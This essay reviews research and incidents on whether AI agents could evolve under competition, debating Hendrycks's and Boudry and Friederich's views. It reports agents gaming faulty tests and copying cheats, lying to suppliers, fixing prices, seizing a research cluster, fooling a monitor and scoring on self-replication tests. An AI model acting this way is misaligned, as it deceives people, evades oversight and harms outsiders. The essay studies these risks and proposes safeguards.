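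A system can also spread by itself with very little general ability. Boudry calls computer viruses the closest existing thing to feral AI. Many viruses copy themselves without anyone's permission, which a highly capable office agent may be unable to do. Boudry and Friederich note, however, that most viruses have no source of variation, which limits their evolution.

Long unsupervised work could still make that power easier to acquire. An agent given passwords and money for an overnight job might rent a server, and it would have more time to copy itself before anyone noticed. But a company can prevent much of this without shortening the job by denying the agent access to its own weights and any way to pay for another machine.

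## Which conditions for ecological competition do today's agents meet?

Today's AI agents differ from one another, pass on their traits and spread at different rates, so they already meet Lewontin's three conditions for selection. But they fall well short of competing for themselves. In tests, agents can do many of the tasks needed to copy themselves, but people still start nearly all the copies, pay for the computers and choose which models to keep.

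### Variation

An agent's behaviour depends on its model, but also on its scaffold, instructions, memory and saved skills. People can change all of these without retraining the model, so agents built on the same model can differ a great deal, as they do in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the experimental system whose agents rewrite their own code.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a single coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent examined the logs of its benchmark attempts, proposed an improvement and wrote it into its own code. The new agent attempted a set of coding tasks and joined the archive if it could still edit code. The archive kept weak agents as well as strong ones, but the strong ones became parents more often.

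The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a standard test of repairing real software, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves ordinary engineering improvements, such as a way to view part of a file instead of all of it, and a procedure for making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

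The underlying model never changed. Zhang and colleagues also tried the original scaffold and the best evolved one with two models that the SWE-bench run had not used:

| Model | SWE-bench score with the original scaffold | With the evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

With the original scaffold, the three models scored within four percentage points of one another. The evolved scaffold added 10 points to one model's score and 40 to another's. A variant's performance can therefore depend heavily on what it is combined with.

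The original agent was deliberately basic, so a well-designed commercial product would probably gain less. The best evolved agent roughly matched the best human-designed open-source agent for SWE-bench. On Polyglot, it scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that the system used to rate agents, but only 30.7% on the whole benchmark. The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good the agent is.

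Two control runs suggest that the gains built up over generations. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept only the latest working version, so a bad change held back every version after it. In the full version, the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents.

People still controlled the selection. Zhang and colleagues fixed the rule for choosing parents, kept the agents in a sandbox and paid for a run that took about two weeks. Their rule also made agents with more offspring less likely to be chosen again, which helps stop one successful line from taking over. Agents that copied themselves freely would face no such limit until they ran short of computers.

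Some other systems leave more of the process to the agents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of a clade, meaning an agent and all its descendants. Researchers still start these systems and supply their computing power.

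Agents vary much less in their underlying models. Most commercial agents run on a few model families, mainly OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, because training a leading model costs far more than writing a scaffold. Around 95% of the agents on the message board in the Hugging Face incident were copies of one model. Selection in such a population has little effect on traits that come from the model's training.

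Models that anyone can download and retrain add variety. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that these models trailed the leading closed models by four to eight months in 2025.

### Inheritance

Agents meet this condition more fully than animals do. Two agents that run the same weights start out the same, and a company can copy an agent's instructions, skills and notes without error. Useful changes can also transfer between model families, as when Zhang and colleagues moved the evolved scaffold from a Claude model to an OpenAI model.

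Agents can also pick up behaviour from one another while they work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments, with methods and predictions fixed in advance. The experiments involved six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or tailor code to them, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Honest agents could submit correct code or report the fault, while cheating agents usually wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

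Agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put them in teams of four or 16 that shared a record of their teammates' code. Software labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid found that the increase was caused by a single sentence in the teams' instructions, which told agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, while only four of 68 team agents cheated without it.

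Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison alone could be misleading, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat may lead its teammates to cheat for the same reason. Vaid therefore planted cheats in the record and varied their number.

| Model | Agents that cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
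|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may behave differently. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, which Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

The agents seem to have passed on a strategy more than a piece of code, since every agent that cheated in the first experiment wrote its own version. Many agents said they copied because of the acceptance. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share that cheated fell from 96% to 68%.

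Rejecting cheats offered only partial protection. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Rejection denied a cheat its reward but left it in the record, where other agents could still learn from it how to pass the faulty test, which they could not learn from any honest submission.

Warnings worked better if they came early. When the record contained one cheat and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning from an honest agent, and two did after a second warning. But when the record had already labelled the cheat "accepted", 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

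To test how far cheating would spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent in each network always cheated, and 64 always submitted honest code. On one programming problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the cheat appeared, and 30% cheated three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, only 12% cheated after three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

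Where cheating spread, the ratio of cheaters to honest agents grew by about half in each round. If that continued, a behaviour would need about 11 rounds to spread from 1% of agents to half. With a 10% copying advantage, it would need 48 rounds. Behaviour can therefore go through many rounds of copying during one job while the models stay the same.

Agents carried much less over from one job to the next. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared without the original conversation. The effect might last longer if a company trained its next model on such transcripts, but Vaid did not test this.

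These experiments are strong evidence that some agents copy rule-breaking from their teammates, but they don't show how often this happens in companies. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and about 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

### AI systems that help to build their successors

New models inherit their traits through the company that trains them, and AI systems now do part of that company's work. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, investigating how much difference the AI systems' work makes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

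METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

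The 80% refers to the increase in speed, not to all progress. If progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI accounts for about 40% of current progress. This share depends on the size of the acceleration, which METR estimated at 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. That range would put AI's share between 7% and 52%. Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

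Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be making researchers work far more than twice as fast. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If only the methods are speeding up, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and AI increases only the labour, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to get four to nine times as much done. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find, and reports that Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve.

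Kwa (2026), also of METR, reasons from the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling and conclusion.

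Agents can speed up research without deciding what the next model will be like. If an agent writes the code for an experiment that a researcher chose, the next model may arrive sooner but still have the traits the researcher wanted. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs that this could change soon. Harris's model, in which each AI system designs its own successors, therefore doesn't yet describe Anthropic.

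### Copying without people

AISI's *RepliBench* divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, setting up a working copy, and keeping that copy running. AISI tests them separately in isolated environments, so no agent spreads during the tests.

In the first *RepliBench* results, from 2025, the best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families of tasks, and on the hardest versions of nine. These scores count a task as solved if the agent succeeds at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt would score about 50%, so a score above 50% doesn't show that an agent can do the tasks reliably. The *RepliBench* paper concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

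On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI found that models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to set up copies and keep them running. It judged them unlikely to replicate under real conditions, where an agent would have to complete several stages in a row without anyone noticing. AISI had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

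Suppose an agent had a 60% chance of completing each of the four stages. If the stages were independent, it would complete all four 13% of the time, so it would need about eight attempts on average to leave one working copy. If people usually shut such agents down before the eighth attempt, each generation would be smaller than the last and the population would die out. An agent's ability to keep running undetected therefore matters as much as its ability to copy itself.

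Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* reports that leading models succeeded in copying themselves to other computers 81% of the time in a 2026 test by the research group Palisade Research, up from 6% a year earlier. Palisade's test differs from AISI's, so the 81% doesn't show an increase over AISI's 60%. A high success rate in a test also doesn't show how long a copy would last once people tried to remove it.

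Lack of access to weights is a separate barrier. Agents built on GPT, Claude or Gemini normally have no copy of their model's weights, but an agent built on a downloadable model may. If the gap of four to eight months held, downloadable models reached the 60% level by about the spring of 2026.

### Money and computing power

Agents increasingly handle money, but it usually belongs to someone else. AISI classified more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents transfer assets or trade instead of just reading data. The listings don't show how many people used these tools or how much money went through them. In most arrangements, the account owner can also withdraw the agent's access.

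Andon Labs had agents run 15 businesses for 77 hours, which is one of the clearest examples of agents having their own budgets. But Andon Labs supplied the $1,000 for each business and was running the agents, so it could stop them whenever it wanted.

All 15 businesses lost money, so none could have supported itself over that period. To survive without a sponsor, an agent would also have to pay for its own model. On the Android benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost about $22 an hour to run. At that rate, 77 hours would cost about $1,700, more than each business started with. A smaller model would cost less but would probably also earn less.

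Agents have also taken control of computing resources that nobody gave them. During the Hugging Face incident, some gained administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI. Seizing a cluster is closer to holding resources independently than spending an allowance is, but OpenAI could still stop the agents once it understood what they were doing.

AISI had a similar incident in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that it ran 122 times, with agents that had access to the open internet. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In both incidents, the people running the agents could switch them off but first had to notice that something was wrong.

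Customers can have less control than operators. Staufer and colleagues found four autonomous agents with no documented way to stop them, though the company hosting such an agent can still shut down the service.

### Who decides which models last?

Some models spread further and last longer than others, which is enough to meet Lewontin's third condition. But people make most of the decisions behind these differences, with developers choosing which models to release and retire and customers choosing which to pay for. Computing power is also scarce enough that one model can gain when another loses, as happened when OpenAI restricted Astra.

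Users can keep a model in service after its developer has decided to replace it. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many people complained. OpenAI removed it again in February 2026. GPT-4o lasted another six months because people liked it, without having to do anything to resist replacement.

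Attachment to AI systems is fairly common. In AISI's survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year, and 4% did so every day. During an outage at a companion chatbot service, posts in its users' online forum rose to more than 30 times the usual number, and many described symptoms of withdrawal such as anxiety. People who post there are probably more attached than most users.

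Companies can come to depend on agents too, judging by how much headcount OpenAI's researchers said they would give up for access to them. A company that depends on agents has a strong reason to keep using them, but a weaker reason to keep any particular one, because it can often switch to another model.

| Condition | State in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Wide in scaffolds, instructions and memory, but narrow in underlying models | A larger number of independent model families |
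| Inheritance | Exact for weights and files; agents also copy one another's behaviour | Learned behaviour that reliably outlasts the conversation |
| Designing successors | AI probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic | Autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training |
| Copying without people | Leading models succeed at many of the necessary tasks in tests | Evidence that agents copy themselves without instructions and keep the copies running outside tests |
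| Holding resources | Agents spend budgets and use accounts that people provide | Enough income to cover an agent's own costs, in an account that people can't take back |
| Differences in survival | Large, but mostly the result of choices by developers and customers | Agents that persist or multiply even when people decide to replace them |

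## Would competition favour agents that harm people?

Even if AI agents came to compete for themselves, the result would depend on which traits helped them spread. Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish agents. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can just as easily favour obedient ones, as it has in dogs.

Hendrycks disagrees with Boudry and Friederich partly because they use "selfish" differently. For Hendrycks, an agent is selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information, such as its code or its habits, often at the expense of others. An AI system that takes over someone's job and leaves them unemployed can count as selfish even if it has no bad intentions and no concept of a person. Boudry and Friederich reserve the word for an agent whose unconditional goals include its own survival. They point out that selfishness in the looser, evolutionary sense can be harmless.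 For example, the genes of cocker spaniels could be called selfish because they manipulate breeders into copying them by producing floppy ears, but this does not make spaniels dangerous.

### Why rivalry might reward bad conduct

Hendrycks argues that a company that has to beat its rivals will use whichever agents get the best results, and agents with looser rules have more ways to get them. Suppose one agent's rule is "don't break the law" and another's is "don't get caught breaking the law". The second can behave exactly like the first most of the time and do better on the few occasions when breaking the law helps. The company then runs more copies of the second agent, perhaps without knowing why it did better.

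Competition would favour agents that gain resources, because money and access help with almost any goal. It would also favour agents that are hard to replace and, where deception gives an advantage, agents that only seem useful.

Evolution has also produced a lot of cooperation, so agents might evolve to treat people well. Hendrycks goes through the main ways in which cooperation evolves and argues that they could work among AI systems and still leave people out. The biologist Martin Nowak's version of the rules makes the reason clear. If c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to whoever receives the help, cooperation can spread when b is large enough compared with c:

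- Kin selection requires rb > c, where r is how closely the two are related. Copies of one AI model have an r of about 1, so they can gain from any help that is worth more than it costs. Between an AI system and a person, r is about 0.
- Direct reciprocity requires wb > c, where w is the chance that the two will meet again and the favour can be returned.
- Indirect reciprocity requires qb > c, where q is the chance that others know how the helper has behaved.

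Both kinds of reciprocity protect people only while they have something to offer. Hendrycks notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens, which can do little for them in return. His comparison applies to AI systems far more capable than people. People still have a great deal to offer agents in 2026, which depend on them for computers, money and nearly all of their copies.

More intelligent agents might also be more moral. Hendrycks argues that this would protect people only if reasoning can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and the agents act on them. Any of these could be true, but relying on all three would be reckless.

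In the last step, Hendrycks compares companies that refuse to go along to a clothing company that insists on using manual looms. The pressure could be much stronger in a war. Military leaders might believe that they will certainly lose unless they give AI weapons more autonomy, and that doing so carries a 10% chance of losing control of the weapons. Many would take that chance, and their opponents could reason in the same way.

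We can infer the direction of the pressure from this, but not its strength. Hendrycks expects it to be strong if AI systems change quickly, differ a lot from one another and face intense economic or international competition.

### Losing influence without a rebellion

People could also lose influence to agents that follow instructions exactly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to workers' pay for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies therefore mostly make what workers want to buy. If AI systems did most of the work, workers would receive less money and have less influence over what companies make.

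Suppose an economy's output triples while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 30%. Workers earn 50% more in total, but their share has halved. If labour's share falls to 10% instead, workers' total pay halves. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of relative influence "relative disempowerment" and cases where people struggle to meet basic needs "absolute disempowerment". Dividends or state payments could make up for lost wages, but people would then depend on whoever controlled those payments.

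Governments face a similar change. They now need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits to one that is funded by oil and can ignore its citizens. Using such a state to redistribute AI wealth would make citizens more dependent on it at a time when it needed them less.

Competition drives this process too, because companies that keep strict human oversight fall behind those that don't. But the process doesn't require any agent to copy itself, own anything or resist being switched off. People could keep deciding which agents to run and still end up with little say over what the economy produces.

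*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind and points out that they all assume technological progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption may be wrong, because voters who lose their jobs could demand restrictions on AI, and companies whose customers have less money could invest less in it. Kulveit and colleagues, however, expect resistance to weaken over time, because companies that profit from AI can spend their growing wealth on influencing politics and public opinion. Much would depend on whether people noticed their loss of influence while they could still reverse it.

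### Could buyers breed docile AI?

Boudry and Friederich argue that selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses what survives. When somebody chooses, the result depends on what they want. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and have killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. This competition was ruthless, but it favoured the opposite of selfishness. Fighting dogs are aggressive because their breeders wanted them to be.

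AI developers select in much the same way. In a blog post about the paper, Boudry observes that companies rush to correct chatbots that encourage suicide, and that some chatbots became so cautious that customers found them boring. AI systems might be easier to domesticate than animals. Cattle still kick and struggle after thousands of years of breeding because they descend from wild animals that had to keep themselves alive. Language models don't descend from such animals, although they learn from text written by people, who do.

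Competition between companies need not change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines they consider dangerous. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had expected competition to erode its standards. Boudry adds that rival states have similar reasons for caution, because they may want killer robots but do not want those robots to kill their makers.

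The two sides are closer on policy than on theory. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that whether competition favours harmful agents depends on regulation and liability as well as on customers' preferences. Hendrycks argues for regulating AI by pointing to US commercial aviation, where deaths fell by 95% in 20 years under an agency that approves new aircraft designs.

The comparison with aviation is imperfect because the people at risk on a plane are mostly the airline's own customers. A company has much less reason to avoid an agent that cheats someone else. Similarly, breeders' interests did more to protect the owners of fighting dogs than to protect the neighbours.

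Boudry and Friederich discuss two other differences. AI has so many uses that regulators can't list the ways it might fail, as they can for a reactor. Engineers also don't fully understand how AI systems produce their results. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed without knowing anything about genes. Some of the breeders' experiments went wrong, as when potato plants turned poisonous, but that did not make the selection blind.

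### What buyers cannot see

Hendrycks's strongest reply is that buyers see an agent's results but not how it got them. For example, the US government meant its emissions tests to reward clean cars, but Volkswagen's polluting diesel cars passed because their software recognised the tests and changed how the engine ran.

How much this matters depends on how often people detect misconduct. Suppose owners make one new copy of each honest agent per cycle. A deceptive agent gets better results, so its owner makes 1.1 copies on average, unless the owner discovers the deception and deletes the agent. If the chance of discovery is d, the average falls to 1.1 × (1 − d) copies, which is more than one whenever d is below about 9%. Deceptive agents would therefore become more common relative to honest ones if owners caught one in twenty per cycle, but less common if they caught one in ten.

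Longer unsupervised intervals can push d below the threshold. Suppose an agent took one deceptive action, and its owner reads five of its actions, picked at random, before deciding whether to copy it. The owner has a 10% chance of finding the deceptive action if the agent took 50 actions, and a 1% chance if it took 500. Automatic monitors can read every action, but they can be misled, as Anthropic's monitor was when it accepted Claude Mythos 5's statements that it was in a simulation.

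Agents might also misbehave only when detection is unlikely. Hendrycks cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argues that societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without eliminating them, because people prone to them behave well when they might be caught. In the example above, an agent that deceived only on the fifth of occasions when detection was least likely might leave 1.02 copies instead of 1.1. If nobody ever caught it, it would still spread, but about a fifth as fast.

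An agent that can recognise a test could fake good conduct during it. 新智元 reported that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench, but that isn't evidence that it faked good conduct, and it did poorly on the test.

Boudry and Friederich consider the deception argument close to circular, because an agent that hides its selfishness to survive selection must already be selfish. For selection to produce such an agent, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without the designers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

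This is a good answer to the fear that agents will evolve a secret wish to survive, but a weaker one to the fear that they will deceive outsiders for their owner's benefit. Such deception requires no wish to survive, and the owner may be happy with the results. Hendrycks adds that careful developers can't solve the problem alone, since others may build agents that are less scrupulous and more successful. By the time a problem is discovered, companies may also depend too heavily on an agent to withdraw it.

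Both sides agree that feral AI systems, after competing for many generations, could well come to seek dominance and resist being switched off, but Boudry and Friederich doubt that ordinary markets lead to feral AI. Boudry says that while they were writing the paper, he came to take evolutionary scenarios more seriously and Friederich came to worry less about them, though Friederich still worries about other ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe.

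### How agents behave when they compete

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of Vending-Bench. Several agents manage vending machines at the same location, each trying to make more money than the others. Futurism reported that in an early game, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices.

In a July 2026 game, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed on a busy tourist street in a simulated San Francisco. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) describes the rules in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*. The agents could email one another under human pseudonyms. They knew that their rivals were AI models but not which ones. They could also write to "management", which always replied that it might or might not act, and never did.

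All three agents were paying $1.50 for a bottle of water. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece 2026, a blog post quoting TechCrunch). Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. According to Сизов, Opus accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report Sol, calling its conduct competitive, not fraudulent. When Opus then matched Sol's price, Sol asked management to punish Opus.

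A simplified version of the game shows why the agreement was fragile. Suppose 300 tourists a day each buy one bottle from the cheapest machine. At $2.15, the three agents sell 100 bottles each and make $65 a day. An agent that drops its price by a cent sells all 300 and makes $192. If its rivals match the new price the next day, each agent makes $64 a day, so the one that cut first has gained $127 and loses only $1 a day afterwards. If its rivals instead cut their prices to $1.50, it loses $65 a day, which wipes out the gain within two days. Breaking the agreement is therefore profitable unless the others retaliate hard or someone enforces it.

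In this game, cooperation among the agents would have harmed the customers, who got a lower price because Sol broke its promise. This is a small example of Hendrycks's point that AI systems can cooperate with one another without cooperating with people.

In September, Andon Labs ran four games between three newer models. Each model had also run a machine alone in six one-year simulations. The last column covers both the games and the solo runs.

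| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in competition | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods that suppliers had not charged for |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected collusion |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments; refused most refunds |

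Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the agent's context contained the true figure or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00. The supplier matched that price, so the lie cut the cost of each soda by 26%.

Lying can be profitable, but GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance of any model running alone, and Andon Labs found that it never lied. Its average was about $1,100 above GPT-6 Sol's, which is roughly the margin of uncertainty that Andon Labs gives for Astra's result. But a simulated year cost $810 with Astra and $104 with Sol. Buyers could choose between them on financial grounds alone, without knowing that Sol lied. Those who wanted the highest balance would choose Astra, while those who wanted the most profit per dollar spent on the model would choose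 Sol.

Conduct improved between successive Claude models but worsened among OpenAI's. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times, rejected it every time and never took part. That fits Boudry and Friederich's view that developers can remove bad conduct, though Andon Labs does not establish what caused the change. Opus 5.5 also made less money than Opus 5 when running alone, which giving up cartels can't explain because there were no rivals to collude with. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Sol was the first that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

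Results can be a poor guide to which agent to copy, even when nobody lies. In Andon Labs' trial with real businesses, which covered only a few days, GPT-6.2 Astra came first without making a sale. Claude Fable 5.2's five businesses made 11 sales but lost an average of $203, more than twice the average loss of Astra's.

Nothing evolves in these games, because nobody copies the winners. They show what agents will do for money and which conduct is profitable. They have no enforcement, so they are probably harsher than real markets, where competition authorities can fine cartels and a cheated supplier can sue.

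### Does cooperation evolve among agents?

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied how agents' behaviour in a donation game changed over generations. Each group had 12 agents built on the same model. A donor could give up some of its resources, and the recipient received twice that amount. Donors could see how recipients had recently treated others. After each generation, the richer half survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before devising their own.

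Recipients gained twice what donors gave up, so Nowak's rule implies that generosity can spread if agents know one another's record more than half the time. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did best, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. When agents could also give up resources to punish others, the Claude groups did better still, but the other two did not. Results also varied between runs of the same model. Selecting agents by wealth therefore doesn't always produce selfish ones, even when half of them are removed in each generation. But the game included no people for the agents to cooperate with or exploit.

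*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested restraint instead of generosity. In one scenario, five agents shared a lake that held up to 100 tonnes of fish. The fish they left each month doubled, up to that limit, so each agent could take ten tonnes a month indefinitely. Most models overfished until the stock collapsed, and even the best sustained its shared resources less than 54% of the time. The researchers attributed the failures mainly to poor foresight. Agents did better when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

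Both experiments used models from 2024, and newer ones may well plan better. It is harder to predict whether they would also be more considerate, since Vaid found that some recent models readily copied their teammates' cheating, while Claude Opus 5.5 did not.

### What the remedies remove and what they cost

Each of these measures acts on a different part of the process.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost or weakness |
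|---|---|---|
| Stop agents from copying themselves | People keep control of reproduction | Hard to enforce on anyone who runs a downloaded model |
| Stop agents from owning assets | Agents keep depending on people for money and computers | Loses some useful automation, so companies try to evade the rule |
| Identify agents and their deployers | Bad conduct can damage a reputation | Users lose some privacy, and criminals won't register |
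| Make deployers liable for harm | Cheating outsiders becomes expensive | Discourages some useful agents |
| Require human approval of successors | People keep control of what new systems are like | Slows development |
| Reward honest conduct | Honest agents spread faster | Someone has to pay for audits |

A ban on self-copying addresses the danger of feral AI most directly and should cost ordinary businesses little. A company could still run as many agents as it liked, as long as people or software under their control started each one. Limits on ownership would cost them more. Kulveit and colleagues include such limits among their proposals but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value companies lose to a rule, the harder they will try to get round it. If only some countries adopt these limits, the strongest economies may end up being those where people have the least influence.

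Liability corrects the weakness in the comparison with aviation, because it makes the buyer pay for harm to outsiders. The payments have to be large enough to make up for undiscovered cases. If a lie earns $100 and victims discover one lie in 20, lying is unprofitable only if the buyer expects to pay more than $2,000 for each discovered lie. Small companies may be unable to pay that much. Identification also helps, because a victim who can't tell whose agent lied can't sue anyone.

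Having a person approve each successor takes time. If a developer's AI systems could produce an improved version every day and approval took a week, a rival that skipped approval could go through seven versions for every one the developer approved. Approval is also only as good as the evidence behind it, so a person who approves whichever version has the best test scores is selecting for test scores.

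Audits don't have to be perfect for competition to favour honest agents. In the earlier example, raising the chance of discovery from 5% to 10% was enough to reverse which agents selection favoured. However, Hendrycks warns that selection could favour agents that deceive themselves. An agent that sincerely believed a dangerous plan was safe would pass any test for lying.

Hendrycks proposes combining many imperfect safeguards. One is a "moral parliament", in which an AI system simulates a debate among delegates for different moral theories and follows the outcome, so that no single theory controls it. Another is an "artificial conscience", a separate program that blocks unacceptable actions. Researchers would also inspect the inner workings of AI systems for signs of deception. If three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful actions and their failures are unrelated, one harmful action in a thousand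 gets past all three, but many more will if the safeguards tend to miss the same actions. Each safeguard also takes resources to run. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power that OpenAI needed for the work it covered.

A riskier proposal is for AI systems to band together against any one of them that tries to seize control. Hendrycks calls this an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. It would fail if one system were stronger than all the others combined, and the systems could also use their ability to cooperate against people. During the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents worked together, and investigators found none that had alerted a person.

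Hendrycks would also withhold legal rights from AI systems for several decades, because rights could prevent people from switching them off. This would harm any systems that could suffer, so Hendrycks advises against building AI systems with that capacity. However, developers have no agreed way to tell whether a system can suffer.

Few of these measures would do much about gradual disempowerment, which can happen even if agents are honest and never copy themselves. Kulveit and colleagues propose first measuring it, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP, the amount AI systems spend without supervision and the fraction of major corporate decisions they make. They also suggest taxing AI revenue to support people's incomes and their participation in important sectors. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

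The most ambitious remedy is to reduce the competition itself. Hendrycks urges companies and countries to cooperate closely enough to remove the pressure to cut corners. That would give up some of the benefits of faster progress. It would also be hard to sustain because, as with the agents' price agreement, each party could gain by breaking it while the others complied. Such agreements can work when someone enforces them. Hendrycks's example is nuclear non-proliferation, where enforcement stopped several countries from developing weapons.
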